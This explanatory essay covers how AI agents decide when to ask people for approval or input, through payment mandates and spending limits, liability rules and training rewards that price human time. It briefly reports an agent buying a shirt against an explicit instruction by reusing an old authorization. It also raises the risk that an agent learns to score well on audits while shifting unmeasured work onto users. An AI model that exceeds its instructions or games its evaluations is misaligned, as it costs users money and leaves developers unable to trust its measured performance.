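Payment companies face the same choice between repeated prompts and broader permission. In November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets agents pay without seeing the user's card number. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). According to Pogorelec's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or something similar.

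OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance by setting limits on spending, categories or time periods, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (Axios, 2026) reports that an earlier agreement between the two companies would also let users restrict which merchants an agent can pay and decide when it must ask for approval.

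A limit saves time if the agent buys things often. If setting one takes three minutes and each approval takes 30 seconds, the user recovers that time after six purchases. But it also matters how the user comes to set the limit. In The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, the Visa executive Jack Forestell imagines a user who approves a thousand purchases before the agent offers to stop checking. Those approvals would be good grounds for trust if the user had read the requests. If the user had approved them by reflex, accepting the offer would give permanent permission to an agent whose purchases the user had never checked.

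The most detailed public design is AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, which Google has given to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. It has two modes. When the user is present, they see the exact order and sign it. When the user is absent, the process has more steps:

1. The agent drafts a mandate, a set of limits such as "two tickets to this concert, at most $200 in total".
2. The user reads the limits on a screen that no language model controls, and signs them.
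3. The agent finds the tickets, puts together an order and signs it with its own digital key.
4. The merchant checks the order against the limits, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the payment.

Ordinary program code does the final check, so an agent can't get past it with a persuasive argument. The protocol recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows. An agent can retry a mandate only if the previous attempt was rejected, so it can't use one permission for several purchases. With such a mandate, the user doesn't have to be available when the tickets go on sale, but each purchase still requires its own signature, unlike with a monthly spending limit.

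Users who give permission in advance have to foresee what could go wrong. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a family that gives an agent $5,000 to plan a holiday. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within the limit, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. A condition such as "ask before booking anything non-refundable" would have helped, but the family would have had to think of it in advance. In AP2, the agent drafts the limits from its understanding of the task, so the user also has to notice if it has misunderstood.

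Permission can also outlast the task it was meant for. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using an authorization the user granted weeks earlier. The retailer can see the valid authorization but not the new instruction. Companies have the same problem with corporate cards. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay under the card's limit and still buy something nobody authorized.

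Who is to blame when a purchase goes wrong also remains unsettled. AP2's signed records can show what the user and each company saw, but the protocol leaves others to resolve disputes. Credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). On that panel, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Wagman says no rule currently decides whether the user, the AI provider, the merchant or the payment company bears the loss, and suggests assigning it to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Card networks did something similar when they made businesses without chip technology pay for certain kinds of fraud.

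A rule like that would give developers a reason to train agents to ask at the right moments. If the loss stays with the user by default, a developer gains little from an agent that stops to ask before booking the wrong weekend. In the formula above, asking is worthwhile only when unauthorized actions are likely enough to be discovered and expensive enough when they are. Liability would make them more expensive, and better records would make them more likely to be discovered. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require agents acting for users to keep such records in real time.

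## Does charging the agent for people's time solve the problem?

A developer who wants an agent to ask at the right moments can charge it for people's time. If the charge covers all the time a handoff takes, at the right rate, the agent earns most by choosing what is best for the agent and the person together. In practice, developers charge for something easier to count, such as questions or words. Those charges leave out some of the person's work and discourage some useful requests.

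### What the right price does

The two-by-two experiment proposed earlier included a price for human effort, m, in the agent's reward, where m = 1 is the real cost. When both m and w, the weight on the agent's own costs, are 1, the agent's gain from a handoff equals the joint gain. It therefore hands over a step exactly when that increases the value of the outcome minus the joint cost. If m is too low, the agent may hand over work it should do itself.

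Too high a price causes the opposite error. Suppose the agent lacks a detail that only the user knows, and the finished task is worth $5. If the agent guesses, it succeeds 50% of the time. If it asks, it succeeds 95% of the time and saves $0.38 that it would have spent looking for clues. Answering takes three minutes of the user's time, worth $2. The joint gain from asking is

5 × (0.95 − 0.50) + 0.38 − 2 = $0.63.

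If training charges the agent double for the user's time, subtracting $4 instead of $2, asking the user loses $1.37. The agent therefore guesses instead, and half the tasks fail.

The price doesn't have to be exact. The table shows which prices lead to the right choice for this question and for the three steps in the two-by-two experiment, with w = 1.

| Step | Right choice | Prices that lead to it |
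|---|---|---|
| Three minutes of human work; the agent is 95% reliable, the person 90% | Agent does it | Above about 0.07 |
| Three minutes of human work; the agent is 80% reliable, the person 90% | Agent does it | Above 0.44 |
| Ten seconds of human work; both are equally reliable | Person does it | Below about 3.5 |
| Three-minute question that raises success from 50% to 95% | Agent asks | Below about 1.3 |

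Any price between 0.44 and 1.3 gets all four decisions right. Closer decisions need a more accurate price, but mistakes on them also cost less. When the agent's own costs are priced correctly, a mistake caused by a wrong price loses at most |m − 1| × h, so a 30% error in the price of a $2 request loses at most $0.60.

All of this assumes that h includes waiting, checking and repair, which is where real designs fall short.

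### A fixed charge for each intervention

An early design charges the same amount every time a person steps in. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model-based Human-Agent Collaboration for Complex Task Solving*, trained a model called ReHAC to decide, at each step of a task, whether an AI agent or a person should act next. Its reward is

T − λC,

where T is the task score, C is the number of human interventions and λ is the charge for each one. In tests with real people on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, raising λ reduced the rate of intervention and also lowered performance.

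To save money, Feng and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of people in most of their other tests. With λ at 0.08, one version had an intervention rate of 51% on HotpotQA but 4% on a set of database tasks. A charge is supposed to allow such variation, since help may be worth much more on one task than on another. However, the charge was the same for looking up a keyword on a Wikipedia page as for writing a database query, even though the query would take most people far longer.

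### A free quota of questions

Another design penalizes the agent only for questions beyond a set quota. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang et al., 2025) used it to train a simulated household robot on a task called Ask-to-Act. A user asks for "the cup" in a home with several cups, and the robot can ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, size or location. It earns rewards for finishing the task, completing intermediate steps and asking useful questions. It loses a little reward for every time step and more for every question over the quota.

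By default, the quota was the smallest number of questions that could identify the object. The trained robot succeeded in 89.8% of tasks in unfamiliar homes but asked 2.6 times the minimum on average, so the penalty didn't keep it within its quota. When Ramrakhya and colleagues trained other versions that could ask up to four more questions without penalty, both the success rate and the number of questions rose.

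The robot has no reason to consider the user's time until it reaches the quota, so it will ask a question worth only one cent. After that, the penalty may stop it from asking a question worth several dollars. Setting the default quota also required knowing how many questions each task needed. A language model with full knowledge of the simulated home could work that out, but nobody has that knowledge in ordinary use.

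A charge can discourage bad questions but doesn't teach an agent to ask useful ones, so the reward for useful questions was important too. A version rewarded only for intermediate steps asked 3.8 times the minimum number of questions and succeeded 34.9% of the time. A version rewarded only for finishing the task never asked anything and never succeeded.

### Separate rewards for needed and needless questions

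In *PACT*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) made the reward depend on whether a question was necessary. They trained a simulated robot that helps a person around the house over several days. Before acting, the robot decides whether to ask what the person wants. Its reward depends on whether its own plan would have been right and on c, the charge for a question.

| | The plan was right | The plan was wrong |
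|---|---|---|
| Robot asks | −c | 1 − c |
| Robot acts without asking | 1 | −1 |

If p is the chance that the plan is wrong, asking earns p − c on average and acting earns 1 − 2p. The robot should therefore ask when p is greater than (1 + c)/3. With c = 0.2, it should ask when the plan is more than 40% likely to be wrong. Even with c = 0, the threshold is still 33%, because the reward also penalizes interruptions in a less obvious way. A robot that asks needlessly loses the reward for acting correctly alone.

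That threshold is the same whatever is at stake. A person would want the robot to ask at a much lower level of doubt before throwing away papers than before fetching a mug, but the robot loses 1 point for either mistake.

The trained robot reached high accuracy while asking less often than a version that relied on a prompt with examples. It tended to ask more at first and less as it learned the person's habits. These results come only from simulated people, whose answers always gave the robot the correct information. The researchers could also check the robot's plan against the simulated person's hidden needs, so they knew which questions were necessary. A developer working with real people would have to estimate which ones were.

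### A charge on the length of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, charge for the words that users have to read and write. The charge is

min(λ × number of tokens, 1),

and training subtracts it from rewards for the quality of the result and for how engaging the conversation is. To score a reply, training simulates the next two turns of the conversation. A question can therefore earn credit for preventing a mistake that the user would otherwise have had to correct.

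In a test with 201 people writing documents, the trained model reduced the time they spent by 10.4% compared with the same model before training. Everyone had to take at least eight turns, so the test couldn't show whether the trained model would have let them finish in fewer.

The model also learned to ask needless questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. One participant complained that it "asked me to repeat information I had already given it". The charge does little to prevent such questions. At the rate used for coding and mathematics, it is 0.02 for a 30-token question with a 10-token answer, while the engagement score can be as high as 1.

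The charge cannot exceed 1, so it stops rising after 2,000 tokens in coding and mathematics and after 10,000 in document writing. Even after training, the model wrote about 2,400 tokens in an average mathematics conversation, so extra length near the end may not have increased the charge.

A charge based on length also misses work that people do outside the conversation. In the coding session at the start, the pasted log would have drawn the largest charge, although copying it took seconds once the tests had finished. Running the tests and clicking through three screens of settings would have added a charge only for the few words of each request.

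### Counting questions, words or minutes

An agent penalized for each question can reduce the penalty by packing several into one message, since a form with ten fields may count as a single question. But M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* that fewer, longer questions can also be an improvement.

M R and colleagues removed details from descriptions of photographs and trained a model to recover them by questioning a simulated user. The model received more reward for each hidden detail that appeared in its final description, and it had a fixed number of questions. After training, its questions were 22 to 37 words longer and the answers were 7 to 10 words longer. The researchers then asked 76 people to recreate photographs with the help of the trained and untrained models. People could stop answering questions whenever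 they liked.

| Average per photograph | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 | −43% |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 | +37% |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 | −18% |

The trained model's images also matched the photographs better. A charge per question would exaggerate how much effort the trained model saved, and a charge per word would penalize it for a change that saved people time. Its longer questions weren't necessarily several questions in one, since it asked fewer yes-or-no questions and a single open question can bring out several details. Time isn't a perfect measure either, because the trained model generated about half as many tokens, so people may have saved some of that time by waiting less.

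Tokens can still be informative. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, estimate the cost of a session as

user tokens + 0.5 × agent tokens,

with the lower weight for the agent's tokens because people read faster than they write. Among travel-planning sessions with the highest quality score, this cost ranged from 854 to 60,324, a seventyfold difference that a success rate would hide.

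Longer sessions tended to produce better literature reviews (a correlation of 0.55 between length and quality) but worse charts (−0.48). Imai and colleagues conclude that a uniform penalty on length would lead to wrong scores on some tasks. The problem is smaller when the reward also counts quality in full, because the gain in quality from a longer session can then outweigh the penalty. They also acknowledge that tokens don't directly measure attention, frustration or the effort of checking whether an answer is correct.

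### Hard questions at the price of easy ones

Under a flat charge, an agent has no reason to prefer a quick choice between two dates to a request for a full account of last year's problems. UserVille's graded penalty, described earlier, addresses this by charging more for questions that demand more of the user. *Ask When It Pays* (2026), a study of robots that search for a particular object, sets a fixed price for each of four types of question. Repeated questions cost the same again, and the robot can't choose its own prices. A successful search scores

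exp(−Σ wₜnₜ),

where nₜ is the number of questions of type t and wₜ is their price. A failed search scores 0.

A failed task scores 0 however many questions the robot asks, so the score is too generous to questions on nearly hopeless tasks. A question that raises the chance of success from 5% to 10% improves the expected score if the charge for it is below 0.69, while one that raises the chance from 50% to 95% does so only if the charge is below 0.64. But if success is worth $5, the first question adds $0.25 in expected value and the second adds $2.25. Subtracting the charge whether or not the task succeeds would avoid this problem.

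Prices by type are also only averages. "Which version are you running?" takes a programmer two seconds and may take someone else ten minutes.

### Silent guesses and later repair

A charge on questions alone makes guessing more attractive, even when a wrong guess creates work for the user. Suppose repairing a wrong guess in the overpricing example takes $3 of the user's time. Asking reduces the chance of a mistake from 50% to 5%, which saves an average of $1.35 in repair time and raises the joint gain from $0.63 to $1.98.

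If training charges the agent double for questions and nothing for repair, the agent still loses $1.37 by asking, but if it charges double for both, the agent gains $1.33. Overpricing people's time therefore does much less harm when the price applies to all of it.

Charging the agent for people's time often misses the time spent repairing its mistakes, because training ends before the repair begins. Wu and colleagues' method would capture a user's correction of a wrong assumption within the next two turns, but not if the user discovers the mistake a month later. A fixed penalty for wrong guesses, as in PACT, can account for the later repair if the developer has a reasonable estimate of how much work it will take.

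Imai and colleagues looked for signs that early questions prevent the need for repair. They ranked sessions by how good the result was relative to the number of tokens used. Users had to repair a misunderstanding an average of 0.22 times per session in the top quarter, compared with 0.83 in the bottom quarter. Agents asked probing questions in 44% of their turns in the top quarter and 27% in the bottom quarter.

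This evidence is weaker than it seems. Agents asked an average of 1.81 probing questions per session in both groups, so the rate was higher in the top sessions only because they were shorter. Short sessions also rank higher because the ranking penalizes length, and they give less opportunity for repair. An experiment that made some agents ask early and others wait would be a better test.

### Simulated users who never tire

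Even if the charge for people's time is exactly right, an agent can ask too much of them if its training exaggerates how helpful they are. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in each conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and Chen compared it with the real one. Among customers who didn't buy, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, versus 13.5% of simulated ones.

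Telling the model that it could be impatient or uninterested barely helped, because it often resisted when playing customers who went on to buy. Refusing a sales pitch is different from tiring of an agent's questions, but Chen also describes other 2026 studies that found simulated users too patient and too cooperative in ordinary tasks.

An overly helpful simulated user makes a handoff look more likely to succeed than it is. In Zhou's planning tasks, described earlier, real people left out the fact needed to correct a faulty plan in 43% of their replies. If 43% of answers in the overpricing example were equally useless, asking would raise the chance of success to about 76% instead of 95%. That would turn a joint gain of $0.63 into a loss of $0.34. An agent trained with perfect answers would ask anyway, even at the correct price.

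Making simulated users impatient doesn't automatically fix this. M R and colleagues trained a second version of their model with users who could stop answering. When they tested both versions with impatient users and a set number of questions, the second version recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users. One likely reason is that the simulated users' patience didn't depend on how good or tedious the model's questions were. Real people answered fewer questions from the better model, and M R and colleagues suggest that they may have stopped once they felt they had conveyed enough.

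Both trained versions also asked too few questions when they could decide when to stop, and so recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details. This happened even though they weren't charged for questions. Training had fixed the number of questions, so they had never learned when to stop, and adding a charge once they could choose could have made them ask even fewer.

More realistic simulated users may help. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a method for training them to show 13 behaviours found in real conversations, such as changing their requirements or not cooperating with clarifying questions. If they are used to train an agent to respect people's time, their cooperation should also depend on how much the agent has already asked of them.

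### Who sets the price?

Zhang and colleagues define the price of attention as the task reward that a user would give up to avoid spending one unit of attention. By this definition, the price depends on the user, but in practice a developer usually sets it before anyone uses the agent.

A single price suits some people badly. The three-minute question in the overpricing example is worth asking if the user's time is worth less than about $53 an hour. Asking it produces a joint gain of $1.63 if the user's time is worth $20 an hour, but a joint loss of $3.37 if it is worth $120 an hour. People also differ in what bothers them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* sets separate prices for interruptions, answers and delays, which would suit a user who hates interruptions but is happy to write a long reply.

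Ramrakhya and colleagues point out that some users would accept a lower success rate in return for fewer questions, while others would answer as many as necessary. They trained a separate robot for each quota of questions. It would be cheaper to train one agent with many different charges for people's time and state the current charge in its instructions, much as DeepSeek does with its effort level for reasoning. The user could then change the charge as easily as any other setting. The agent would need this training because models without it often respond badly to stated costs, as the experiments with paid experts showed.

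In a team, an agent that prices people's time at their wages and minimizes joint cost would send each chore to the lowest-paid person who could do it. That may be efficient for the employer, but it would fill some people's days with the agent's errands. A team could avoid this by pricing everyone's time equally or limiting how much work the agent gives to any one person.

A developer that sells an agent for a flat monthly fee also has a financial incentive to set m too low, because it pays for the agent's computing but not for its users' time.

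An evaluation can penalize questions by an amount that nobody chose deliberately. He et al. score a robot by dividing its accuracy by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.60. If it asked a question at every other step and was then right 85% of the time, it would score 0.57. Many people would prefer the robot that asks, but a developer who relied on this score would choose the one that doesn't.

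Some people want more involvement than the task strictly needs. Imai and colleagues give the example of a student, for whom an immediate answer saves time but defeats the purpose. M R and colleagues argue that questions can give users more say in what a model creates for them. A novelist may also enjoy answering questions about a plot. A developer could give such questions a negative cost, but the agent would then earn a reward for asking anything. Counting what the person learns or decides as part of V would be safer, because the agent would then earn a reward only for questions that help the person learn or decide something.

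### Quotas, instructions and audits

A charge for each question lets the agent ask more when the answers are worth more, whereas a quota sets the same limit for every task. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) links the two through the shadow price of a limit, which is the charge that would have the same effect. Suppose each question takes $0.50 of a user's time and the quota is two. In one task, the agent has three possible questions, worth $3, $2.50 and $1. The quota blocks the $1 question, as a charge between $1 and $2.50 would, even though the answer is worth more than the user's time. In another task, the questions are worth $0.60, $0.40 and $0.10. The quota allows the $0.40 question, even though the answer is worth less than the user's time. With a charge of $0.50, the agent would ask all three questions in the first task and only the $0.60 question in the second.

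That comparison assumes that the developer knows the price and that the agent can estimate what each answer is worth. When the price or the estimate is badly wrong, a quota at least limits the damage, as the interruption budgets described earlier do. A user may also find "no more than two questions" easier to understand than a price. Approvals that the rules require should be exempt under either method, for the reasons given earlier.

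Instructions take little effort to write, and users can read and change them. They suit clear cases, such as a rule against asking people to run commands that the agent can run itself. They are less reliable where the agent has to make trade-offs. Wu and colleagues also tested their untrained model with a prompt that told it to ask clarifying questions and avoid repetition. One participant said the prompted model asked the same questions "over and over", and people finished 15.6% faster with the trained model. The model was small and is now old, and current models follow instructions much better.

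An audit can include costs that appear too late for training. A developer could sample finished sessions, record how long people spent on the agent's requests, add the time spent on repairs in the following weeks, and compare the total with the kind of replay described earlier. Satisfaction surveys are a poor substitute for this audit. When Imai and colleagues compared sessions of similar quality, only one of six user ratings clearly fell as the cost of the interaction rose. In the chart task, people were more confident in their results after sessions with higher interaction costs.

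An audit can't help the people whose sessions it covers, but the developer can use it to correct the charge for the next version of the agent. If users take one minute to answer questions that training counted as three, the developer can cut the charge by two-thirds. If the agent asks fewer questions but users make more repairs, it is probably guessing too often, and the developer can raise the penalty for wrong guesses. The developer should keep some of the audit's measures out of training, because an agent trained on all of them could learn to score well while shifting work that the audit doesn't measure.
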